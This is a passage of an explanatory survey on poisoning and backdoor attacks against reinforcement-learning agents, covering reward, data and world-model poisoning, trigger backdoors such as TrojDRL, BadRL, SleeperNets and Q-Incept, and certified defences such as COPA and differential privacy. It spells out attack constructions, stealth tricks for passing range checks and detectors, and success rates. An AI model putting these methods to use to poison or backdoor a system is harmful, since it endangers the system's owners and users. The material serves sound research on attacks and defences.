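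Zhang and colleagues also prove that no attack can succeed if the cap on changes to each reward is small enough. On the dry road, their formulas give the same two numbers as the bounds above. An attacker limited to changing each reward by less than 0.02 can't make a Q-learner settle on slow driving, but one who can change it by more than 0.36 can. These limits rise with the gap in value between the best action and the target action. Designers who can choose the rewards could therefore make poisoning harder by making good actions clearly better than bad ones.

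### Poisoning through another agent

An attacker may be able to poison a policy without tampering with its data, rewards or environment. Suppose another car swerves at the vehicle whenever it drives fast during training, causing more than one fast step in nine to end in the ditch. Every record in the log is accurate, so an audit for false entries would find nothing, but the data come from driving near a hostile driver who will be absent when the vehicle is put to use.

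*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) analyses attacks in which the attacker controls a peer that trains alongside the victim. The victim is still learning and adapts to the peer's behaviour, whereas earlier work used hostile opponents against policies that had finished training.

The attacker's power is harder to assess than with direct poisoning. In an example from the paper, the peer plays A or B, and the victim plays A, plays B or does nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing. The peer normally plays A, so the victim learns to play A. The attacker wants the victim to learn to do nothing. However the peer mixes its moves, one of them comes up at least half the time, so the victim can earn at least 0.5 on average by playing that move. The attack can therefore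 work only if the peer randomises and r exceeds 0.5 by the required margin. An attacker with direct access to the rewards could raise r above 1.

In larger tasks, deciding whether any behaviour by the peer would force the target policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. That doesn't protect any particular victim, and the researchers' algorithms found low-cost attacks in their experiments.

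### When a target policy is out of reach

The result that every target policy is achievable assumes that rewards can be unlimited. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) require altered rewards to stay between 0 and 1, like the originals, and let the attacker interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy. They prove that under these rules, some target policies can't be forced by changing rewards alone, and some can't be forced by changing actions alone.

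Changing rewards can fail to produce the policy an attacker wants. Suppose a vehicle reaches a junction where the left road gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever and the right road gives 1. The attacker wants the vehicle to turn left, and otherwise to drive normally on whichever road it is on. Cutting the reward for turning right to 0 isn't enough, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the right road is still worth 9 from the junction and the left road about 1. The attacker can't reduce the rewards on the right road either, because the target policy includes driving normally there.

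An attacker with both powers can overcome this obstacle. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker secretly replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. To the learner, turning right then seems to lead down the left road and earn no reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that this attack forces any target policy on any learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate, which is roughly the square root of the number of episodes T. The total amount of manipulation also grows roughly as √T, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, training for 100 times as many episodes requires only ten times as much manipulation.

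These results show that impossible cases exist, but not how to tell whether a given task is one of them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test looks for altered rewards that stay within bounds, leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged, and make each target action best by as wide a margin as possible. If the widest margin is positive, an attacker can force the target policy while the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training. If it is zero or negative, no such attack exists, even against a standard learner with no defences, and the task is "intrinsically robust" to that target.

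The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including one in which the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. A neural network first learned a linear approximation of each task. Where the test predicted vulnerability, the attack produced the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it predicted robustness, the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases. The approximation varies between training runs, so the same task can be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The guarantee covers the approximation, which may differ from the task itself.

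### Lowering performance without choosing a policy

Many attackers would be content with any bad policy. Researchers at MPI-SWS treat this as the same problem as forcing one specific policy, except that the target is every policy whose value falls below some level. A crude version of the attack reverses the sign of each reward, so the learner seeks out what it should avoid.

An attacker who only wants the policy to perform poorly usually needs less knowledge. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) shows that changing the rewards in a small fraction of training steps made several standard algorithms learn poor policies, even though the attacker didn't know the algorithm or how the environment worked. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes an attack that reduced Atari agents to nearly random play just by delaying or omitting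 rewards, and a targeted attack that made agents take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the chosen states.

Offline learners can't collect more data about situations that their records barely cover. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this limitation. The attack finds rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a log of mostly straight driving, and alters them slightly so that they resemble common ones. Changing 1% of the data by a magnitude of 5% reduced performance by 90%. An attacker with access to only 1% of the data achieved 86% of the full effect.

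Their explanation is that gaps in coverage multiply along a sequence. If a policy takes some action twice as often as it appears in the records at each of ten steps, it produces that sequence 2^10, or 1,024, times as often, and the theoretical limit on the error in its estimated value rises by up to the same factor. This shows only how large the errors could become, so the evidence that the attack works comes mainly from the experiments.

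Attackers can also choose more carefully which records to alter. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for applying the same limit on changes to every record. It puts most of the change into records that already conflict strongly with the learner's value estimates, since these have the most influence on training.

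The newest target is the world model, a network that predicts the next state so that an agent can plan by simulating the results of its actions. Developers often fine-tune such models on data from the robots that use them. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack, SWAAP, that alters only the recorded next states in a limited share of this data. SWAAP first searches for a false world model that is close to the true one but leads to bad plans. It then adjusts the records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards the false one. The attack substantially reduced performance across a range of simulated control tasks and evaded the detectors tested, although none of them had been adapted to it. The researchers aim for low performance rather than a specific target policy partly because there may be no world model that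 is both close enough to the true one and able to produce that policy.

### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Recorded rewards | The whole dataset and the learner's method | Target policy |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Rewards or transitions | The true task, but not the learner's algorithm | Target policy |
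| Zhang and colleagues | Live rewards | The true task and the learner's current estimates | Target policy |
| Rangi and colleagues | Live rewards and actions together | Neither the task nor the algorithm | Target policy |
| Xu and colleagues | Live rewards | Neither the task nor the algorithm | Low performance |
| Zhou and colleagues | Recorded states and actions | Some of the data, enough to train a trial agent | Low performance |
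| SWAAP | Recorded next states | The victim's model and training method, in the main tests | Low performance |

An attacker can make up for missing knowledge with greater access. The attacker studied by Rangi and colleagues knows nothing about the task but must be able to intercept every action and reward that passes between the learner and its environment. Someone who supplies a public dataset has far less control and would need to know the task well to force a particular policy.

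An attacker can also learn about the task during the attack. In one approach that MPI-SWS describes, the attacker first gives the learner random rewards to keep it exploring, and watches it to narrow down what the task could be. The attacker then designs rewards that make the target policy optimal in every version of the task that is still possible. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the transition probabilities. The attacker can randomly swap the labels of the states that the learner observes during training, so that the learner gets a false model of the environment's transitions.

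Nearly all of these attacks are designed for a victim that runs a standard algorithm and trusts its data. Researchers at MPI-SWS expect defences to work by changing that behaviour or by requiring more tampering than an attacker can manage.

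## How much poisoned data can a learner provably tolerate?

An attacker who controls all of the data can teach a learner anything, so every guarantee against poisoning depends on a limit on how much the attacker can change. Some researchers certify a trained policy by proving that its actions or reward would stay much the same whatever the attacker did within that limit. Others study the learning algorithm and prove how far the policy it learns can fall short of the optimal one when a given share of the data is corrupt.

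### Policies that vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates of this sort for offline reinforcement learning. It splits the trajectories (each the record of one episode) into groups, trains one policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. A trajectory's own contents determine its group, so altering one trajectory doesn't move any of the others. An attacker who adds or deletes a single trajectory can therefore change only one of the policies.

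Suppose 50 policies vote on the vehicle's speed on dry road, and "fast" beats "slow" by 31 to 19. Each vote that the attacker switches from fast to slow narrows the gap by two. After any five changed votes, fast still wins by at least 26 to 24. A sixth can produce a tie at 25, which fast wins if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different groups, so five changes cover only two replacements.

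The owner doesn't need a clean dataset to use this result. If the vote on the available data is 31 to 19, then training on any dataset within five changes of it, including the unknown clean one, would lead to the same choice. As with false observations, a certified choice can still be bad, for example if unpoisoned but unrepresentative logs lead most of the voters to choose speeding on ice.

The number of voters also limits how many changes can be tolerated. Even a unanimous vote of 50 tolerates only 25, however large the dataset. Wu and colleagues had 121,892 trajectories for the Atari game Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout, so their best certificates covered only about 0.02% and 0.01% of the data. To tolerate changes to 1% of the trajectories, an owner would need so many voters that each would have at most 50 trajectories to learn from.

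### From one action to a whole episode

A certificate for one action is useful at a critical moment, such as when a vehicle must brake for a pedestrian. But it doesn't limit the damage over a whole episode, since a single changed action can take the policy into states it would otherwise never visit.

COPA bounds the total reward by working out which actions an attacker who can make a given number of changes could cause in each state. It then searches the resulting branches for the lowest total reward, much as CROP does for false observations. The method works only with a fixed starting state, a limited set of actions and an environment without randomness. The number of branches grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues certified only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

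Votes can be close at some steps even when the right action was clear just before, so COPA has two further voting rules that also use recent states. One adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent steps. The other chooses the number of steps each time to get the widest average margin.

In an example from the paper, six policies split three to three in the current state, so changing one policy can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for the first action and 6 for the second, so the decision survives changes to two policies. Under the flexible rule, the decision survives a change to only one, because an attacker who controls two policies can also make the rule switch to a window containing just the current state.

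Using old votes lowers performance when the right action changes quickly. The table gives average rewards without poisoning for 50 voters trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. Highway is a driving simulator.

| Task | One policy trained on all data | Vote on current state | Votes from last four states | Flexible window, up to five states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
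| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

Recent votes are still relevant in Freeway because the player mostly keeps moving forward, whereas the paddle in Breakout must change direction often. Voting also takes time. An episode of Freeway took 79 seconds to run with the flexible rule and 50 voters, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

### Certificates from differential privacy

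In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) instead use differential privacy, a property of randomised algorithms that was originally used to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much any single record can influence the result, so people can't learn much about that record from the result. The same limit prevents an attacker from changing the result much by falsifying a record.

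Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible policies,

Pr(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a policy in S) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that one record has little influence. The same inequality holds for datasets that differ in several records, but with larger ε and δ. To satisfy the inequality, the training algorithm limits how much any record can contribute to a network update and then adds random noise. A record can be a single step or a whole trajectory, depending on which attack the owner wants to guard against.

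If total reward always lies between 0 and b, and training on clean data gives an average reward of J, then training on the poisoned data gives at least

e^(−ε) (J − bδ),

where ε and δ are the values for the number of records the attacker can change. Suppose noisy training on clean logs produces a vehicle policy worth 13.79 on dry road, where no policy can collect more than 20. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, poisoning can't reduce the value below 10.2, which is slightly better than always driving slowly.

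Liu and colleagues get their best results from a variant called Rényi differential privacy. It limits the Rényi divergence of order α, a kind of average of the ratio between the two probabilities, and gives a tighter bound on the influence that builds up over many training steps. The guaranteed reward becomes e^(−ε) (b^(−1/α) J)^(α/(α−1)). In one Freeway test, certificates for single actions tolerated an average of 58.7 changed trajectories with the Rényi version and 0.7 with ordinary differential privacy.

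Certificates for single actions also use votes, here from 50 policies trained with different random noise. Each action's share of the votes estimates how likely training is to produce a policy that chooses it. Differential privacy limits how far poisoning can shift these probabilities, so poisoning cannot change the leading action if the lowest probability it could have is still higher than the highest any other action could have. Because the probabilities are estimates, this guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, whereas COPA's vote count is exact.

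### Is the improvement from 0.008% to 7%?

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the original reward in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. For Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because they appear to refer to datasets of very different sizes. The new Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the COPA figure makes sense only for the original dataset of 121,892.

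The new guarantee holds for up to roughly 70 poisoned trajectories in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, compared with 10 and 16 for COPA. It applies to the average reward over full episodes, which last about 2,000 steps in Freeway and 600 in Breakout. COPA's guarantee applies to particular shortened episodes, in which it could certify at most 5 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

A fairer comparison uses the certificates for single actions, which Liu and colleagues calculated for both methods using DQN-trained policies with similar clean performance.

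| Game and method | Average clean reward | Average number of changed trajectories tolerated | Highest number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway, differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout, differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The gain is large in Freeway. In Breakout, the average state is only a little safer, although some states are much safer. The new method also works in environments with randomness. For total reward, it also works with continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements.

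Both methods provide their guarantee at some loss of reward. Without noise, the same DQN training scored 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout. Adding more noise strengthens the certificates but lowers reward further, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. At the highest noise level in Breakout, DQN scored 268.4, while another algorithm, C51, fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

### How far below optimal must a learner fall?

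A certificate is relative to the policy that clean training would have produced, which may itself be poor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the learned policy with the optimal one. Their attacker inspects the dataset and replaces a fraction ε of the recorded steps with arbitrary data. The task is a linear MDP with d features and episodes of H steps.

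"Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than roughly dHε, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the fraction of the data altered. This holds even with unlimited data and even if the attacker alters only rewards, because the attacker can concentrate on whatever the data cover least. Suppose a task has 100 combinations of state and action. The rarest makes up at most 1% of the records, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the dataset can alter every record of that combination. In ordinary prediction problems, by contrast, robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features.

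The same thing happens in the driving example. The competitor who wanted the vehicle to slow down had to relabel 62 of the 1,000 fast steps on dry road. If the full log holds 10,000 steps, those 62 steps are 0.62% of the data but 6.2% of the relevant records.

How close a learner can get to this limit depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the possible states and actions. With full coverage, the log contains a reasonable share of both slow and fast driving on both surfaces. For this case, Zhang and colleagues use a standard method that estimates action values by regression, working backwards from the last step, but they replace ordinary regression with a version that resists outliers. The part of the shortfall due to poisoning is proportional to ε, and the method can be run without knowing ε.

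With partial coverage, the log only has to cover the policy that the learner is compared against, such as driving fast on dry road and slowly on ice. The learner must then be pessimistic, lowering its value estimates for actions with little evidence behind them. It needs ε, or a good upper limit on it, to set the size of the reduction. The guarantee is also weaker, because the shortfall now grows with the square root of ε. At 1% corruption the square root is 10%, though other factors also affect the bound.

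Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend the analysis beyond linear tasks and obtain a shortfall proportional to the total corruption. Their algorithm gives less weight to records that have few others like them, because false data do the most harm there. In linear tasks, it limits the effect of corruption as well as any algorithm can. The result requires a known corruption level and data that cover the task well. It also applies when an attacker interferes during data collection, where one false observation can affect everything the collector does afterwards.

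*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a similar result for learners that first estimate how the environment works. With full coverage, its upper and lower bounds on the harm from corruption differ by about a factor of H.

Learning from human preferences depends on coverage in the same way. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the shortfall is almost proportional to ε with full coverage. It grows with the fourth root of ε under a weaker condition, and with the square root of ε under another condition. When ε is 1%, its fourth root is about 32%.

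All these limits describe the worst task in a large class. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some tasks resist reward poisoning even when the learner has no defence.

### Why recorded data are harder to protect

Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no offline learner can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows which it has. Their argument uses a choice between two actions, which could be two routes to work. A log holds 1,000 trips, 100 by route A and 900 by route B, with 75% of the A trips and 50% of the B trips recorded as on time.

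If the log is clean, A is better. But an attacker who can alter 5% of the log could have changed 50 late trips on A into punctual ones, in which case A's true punctuality rate is 25% and B is better. The log would be identical in both cases, and a million trips in the same proportions would not resolve the uncertainty. Choosing A loses 25 percentage points if the log is corrupt, and choosing B loses the same amount if it is clean. A learner that accounts for the possibility that 5% of the log is false can at least choose B as the safer option.

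An online learner can test the routes itself. If it takes each of the two routes 500 times and the attacker can still falsify 5% of the 1,000 trips, the attacker can alter at most 50 of the 500 results for A. This shifts A's rate by no more than 10 points, too little to hide a difference of 25. However, Zhang and colleagues note that one online algorithm could handle an unknown, constant share of corruption only if it was given a policy that already explored the task well.

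Trusted data can partly make up for the lack of interaction. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of vetted demonstrations to train a classifier, which gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the vetted ones. An imitation learner then trains on the weighted data. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker altered the data, but it doesn't provide a certificate of robustness.

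### Defences against false rewards

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that gets the learner to adopt the target policy, as in the standard attack, but puts no limit on the size of that change. Such an attacker stops as soon as the target policy beats each alternative by a chosen margin. If an alternative trails by exactly this margin, the attacker may have made it look worse than it is.

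The learner can use these near-ties to infer which true rewards could have led to the ones it sees. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over those possible rewards. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the learner can solve this optimisation problem efficiently, and the policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards.

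In a chain of four states, the target policy appeared to score 0.11 but actually scored −0.42. The defence policy scored 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34, so the defence recovered a little over half of the score lost to the attack.

The learner has to guess the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defence gives no protection because it returns the target policy. If it is too high and nobody has touched the rewards, the learner may reject an optimal policy. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose a larger margin, but would have to change the rewards more. Random noise added after the attack also makes the near-ties harder to find. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in some tasks the defended policy can be worse than the attacker's target, with no limit on how much worse.

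### Certified and observed robustness

Liu and colleagues also tested their defence against two attacks in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using a dataset of 2,000 trajectories. One replaced rewards with random numbers and the other reversed their signs. The policy's average reward was 87.0 without an attack.

| Share of trajectories poisoned | Reward after random attack | Reward after sign reversal | Certified minimum |
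|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The true worst-case reward lies between the certified minimum and the lower of the two observed rewards. Neither attack searches for the most harmful change or alters the recorded states or actions, so a better attack would probably do more damage. The certified minimum may also be lower than necessary, and these results can't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

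The proofs about learning algorithms are harder to compare with experiments. They show how the shortfall grows with corruption but leave out constant factors, so an owner can't use them to calculate a minimum reward for a particular dataset. Ye and colleagues tested their idea on three simulated robots, but they used neural networks and treated the corruption level as a setting to tune, so their proof doesn't cover these experiments. Across four types of corruption, their method had an average score of 2,213, about twice the 1,084 of the same method without the weights.

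Scores in those tests depended heavily on the type of attack. With random changes to the rewards in HalfCheetah, SAC-N, an ordinary offline algorithm, scored 7,358 and the weighted method scored 7,300. When an adversary altered the rewards, SAC-N fell to −56 and the weighted method to 1,017.

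## How can a policy perform well and still contain a backdoor?

A vehicle with a backdoor, such as the one that speeds on ice only when a certain roadside sign is in view, can drive normally in every ordinary test. Poisoning that teaches a vehicle to drive slowly on dry road is easier to notice because the vehicle is visibly slow.

### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the policy to take a chosen target action whenever the trigger is present, and to perform as well as a normally trained policy the rest of the time. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, put this formally. Write δ(s) for the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ for the target action, π⁺ for the policy that comes out of poisoned training, and π for the one that clean training would have produced. The attacker tries to

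- maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over the ordinary states s (attack success), and
- minimise the average gap between the values of π⁺ and π over the same states, in the original task without triggers (attack stealth).

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) extends the definition of attack success to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, where the policy only has to come close to the target. "Stealth" here refers only to how well the finished policy performs, so an attack can count as stealthy even if it leaves very odd-looking rewards in the training records.

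These aims are compatible because a policy's behaviour in states that never occur during testing has no effect on its measured value, just as the dry-road tests could not reveal speeding on ice. Adding the roadside sign to the driving task gives four states, since the road can be dry or icy and the sign can be present or absent. Tests on roads without the sign check the action in only two of these states. Four deterministic policies pass, all worth 13.79 on dry road and 10 on ice, but two of them speed on ice when the sign is in view. With k actions and n triggered states, k^n policies would look equally good.

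If the sign appears by chance on one trip in a million, 10,000 test trips have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if one does, a fast step on ice ends safely four times out of five, so the tester might see nothing wrong.

Clean training data don't contain the sign either, so they don't correct the behaviour. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes earlier attacks that exploit this. The backdoored policy matches the original in every state that the original could reach undisturbed. It differs only in the other states, and the trigger moves the system into those.

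In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy satisfying both aims always exists if no triggered state occurs in the clean task and each targeted state has a single best action. The second condition only rules out ties. But proving that such a policy exists doesn't give an attacker a way to make a learner find it.

### A fixed bonus for obeying the trigger

*TrojDRL* (2019) was the first demonstration of a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies. The researchers trained networks to play six Atari games. At regular intervals during training, they stamped a small patch onto the screen image and replaced the reward for that step with +1 if the network took the target action and −1 otherwise.

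The penalty matters because the training algorithm strengthens an action according to how much better it turns out than the average action in the same state. If every action earned the same bonus when the patch was visible, the policy would learn to expect higher reward in those states, but the bonus wouldn't lead it to prefer any particular action.

The attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. To test it in Breakout, the researchers began showing the patch at a random moment and counted the steps until the player lost a life.

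| Player | Average steps to losing a life, patch showing | Average steps, no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 723 | 613 |
| Backdoored; attacker changed observations, rewards and actions | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoored; attacker changed observations and rewards only | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoored to act at random | 20 | 741 |

Without the patch, the four players were indistinguishable, because individual games varied by several hundred steps. The attacker gained no clear advantage from being able to override the player's actions during training. The random-action backdoor did as much damage as the targeted ones, but planting it required poisoning more states.

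### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a fixed bonus and penalty cannot achieve both aims in every task. The icy road shows why. Suppose the sign appears at one step, and the attacker wants the vehicle to take a single fast step and then drive slowly as before. The attacker replaces the reward for that step with c if the vehicle goes fast and −c if it goes slow. At a discount factor of 0.9, slow driving is worth 10 from the next step on, and a fast step has a 0.8 chance of staying out of the ditch. The two choices are therefore worth

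- fast: c + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = c + 7.2
- slow: −c + 0.9 × 10 = −c + 9.

Driving fast has the higher value only if c exceeds 0.9, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, slow driving is worth 100 and the two choices are worth c + 79.2 and −c + 99, so c must exceed 9.9. A vehicle trained with a bonus of 1 would ignore the sign, because the value of future driving has grown tenfold while the bonus has stayed the same.

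If the attacker chooses a much larger c, it can spoil clean performance. For example, the discount factor might again be 0.9, and the sign might appear on 5% of steps on dry road, each time adding c to the reward for going fast. Once c passes about 26, the vehicle drives slowly on dry road whenever the sign is absent, because it gains more by staying out of the ditch to collect later bonuses than by going fast now. The backdoor works, but the owner can see that the vehicle drives badly.

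The proof uses one example of each failure. In one task, not taking the target action leads to a state that keeps giving a reward of c, which outweighs a single bonus if the discount factor is high enough. In the other, a longer route to the finish offers an extra chance of a bonus, so the learner takes that route even when no trigger is present. In both cases the proof fixes c first and then constructs a task in which it fails. An attacker who knows the task can still look for a c that works there, and in many tasks one exists.

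### Rewards that cancel the future

The remedy in SleeperNets is to let the false reward depend on what happens next. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state under the learner's current policy. A learner judges an action by its reward plus γV(s′), so the future cancels and only the 1 or 0 remains. The value of a triggered state then equals the probability that the policy takes the target action in it.

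On the icy road at a discount factor of 0.99, a fast step that ends safely gets a reward of 1 − 99 = −98 and leads to a future worth 99, for a total of 1. A fast step that ends in the ditch gets a reward of 1 and has no future, so its total is also 1. A slow step gets a reward of −99 and leads to the same future worth 99, for a total of 0. The ditch no longer lowers the total for a fast step, and the target action, going fast, is better by 1 at any discount factor.

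This alone would make a clean state that leads to a triggered one appear to lead to a value of at most 1 instead of 100, and the learner would start avoiding the sign. To prevent this, the attacker also corrects the reward for the step into the triggered state, adding γ times the difference between the next state's value without the trigger and its value with it. On the ice, with a policy that obeys the sign, this adds 0.99 × (100 − 1), or 98.01. Every clean state then has the same value as in the original task, whatever policy the learner is following.

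Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the resulting poisoned MDP:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in all of them.
- A policy is optimal in the clean states if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

A learner that solves the poisoned MDP perfectly therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims. Better learning algorithms don't help the owner here, since the backdoor is part of the optimal solution.

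The theorems assume that triggered states never occur in the clean task and that each triggered state comes from exactly one clean state. Without this separation, the false rewards would interfere with the real ones. The attacker must also know the value of every state under the learner's current policy, which nobody does in practice. SleeperNets estimates these values after an episode ends by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each step. It then alters the episode's record before the learner trains on it. Earlier attacks had to choose each false reward as the step happened.

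Even with perfect estimates, the theorems describe only the optimal policy in the poisoned MDP. A neural network uses the same weights for clean and triggered states and rarely finds that policy, so experiments are needed to measure how close it gets.

### Results in six environments

The researchers compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and BadRL. They measured attack success by adding the trigger to every observation in a clean episode and averaging the probability of the target action. Clean return is a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's return, capped at 100%. Each cell shows attack success, then clean return, both averaged over three training runs.

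| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
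| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

The results mostly fit the theory. In Highway Merge, the vehicle should merge left, but the target action is to merge right, which can easily cause a collision. Taking that action loses a lot of future reward, and the attacks with fixed rewards do worst. In Breakout, where one wrong move seldom matters, all three attacks succeed.

However, the older attacks were at a disadvantage because the researchers wanted to compare only the reward methods, so they used a TrojDRL that could not override actions and a BadRL with a hand-made trigger. Cui and colleagues report 100% success for the full BadRL in four Atari games. Clean returns also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in Safety Car, so the 96.5% there is a rough figure.

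The cancelling term also doesn't explain all of SleeperNets' advantage. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets reached close to 100% attack success with a fixed bonus of 20 and no cancelling term, apparently because it could still correct the reward one step earlier. But in Car Racing, attack success was about 23% without the cancelling term and at least 97% with it.

### Conspicuous rewards and deep access

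The real rewards on the icy road are 0, 1 and 2. The false ones in the example run from −99 to about +99, so a check for values outside the normal range would find them immediately. The SleeperNets paper acknowledges that its rewards can grow without limit.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that in Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch such values without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which removes the excess. When all rewards were kept within the normal range, SleeperNets succeeded only 1.5% of the time in Highway Merge, even with 10% of the steps poisoned, though it still reached 100% in Breakout.

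On the icy road, the same limit means the attacker can set the reward for going fast no higher than 2 and the reward for going slow no lower than 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, the attack barely succeeds, since going fast is worth 9.2 and going slow is worth 9. At 0.99, the attack fails because going fast is worth 81.2 and going slow is worth 99.

A range check is still only a partial defence, because an attacker can also falsify the recorded actions. The 2025 paper's Q-Incept attack finds steps where the learner's action turned out well. It adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. On the icy road, it would record a safe slow step as a fast step in view of the sign. At a discount factor of 0.99, going fast then seems to be worth up to 2 + 99 = 101, even though no reward is above 2.

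The idealised version of this attack also provably achieves both aims, with the same separation between clean and triggered states. In experiments with rewards kept in range, Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven environments, 93.2% in a network-defence task and 61.6% in Highway Merge. The falsified actions differ from what the learner did, so an owner with a separate log could find the discrepancy.

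All these attacks need deep access to the training process. SleeperNets assumes the attacker has broken into the training machine and can read and rewrite observations and rewards there. BadRL needs a simulator of the task, and its strongest version overrides the learner's actions. Someone with that much access might find it easier to alter the simulator or the policy's weights directly. The theorems establish how much an attacker can achieve by changing observations and rewards, but not how often anyone could get the access to do so.

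### Poisoning fewer steps, less visibly

An attacker can poison fewer training steps by choosing those where the target action does the most harm. BadRL ranks states by the value of the best action minus the value of the target action. On ice at a discount factor of 0.9, one fast step followed by slow driving is worth 9.2 instead of 10, so the difference is 0.8. On dry road, going fast is already the best action, so the difference is zero and a BadRL attacker would not poison those steps. In the Atari tests, this selection and an optimised trigger reduced the share of poisoned training steps to 0.002–0.003%, about a tenth of TrojDRL's.

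Attacks from 2026 apply similar ideas to fixed datasets and use less noticeable triggers. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) poisons the records that a trained value network predicts worst, since these have the most influence on learning. Its trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but normal value without changing the readings that usually change with it. Each number passes a range check, and only the combination is unusual. This helps the attack work against offline algorithms that avoid anything unlike their data. The table shows average rewards for a simulated walking robot trained with one such algorithm.

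| Records poisoned | No trigger | Trigger every 10th step | Trigger every 20th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, chosen at random | 3,485 | 2,972 | 3,290 |
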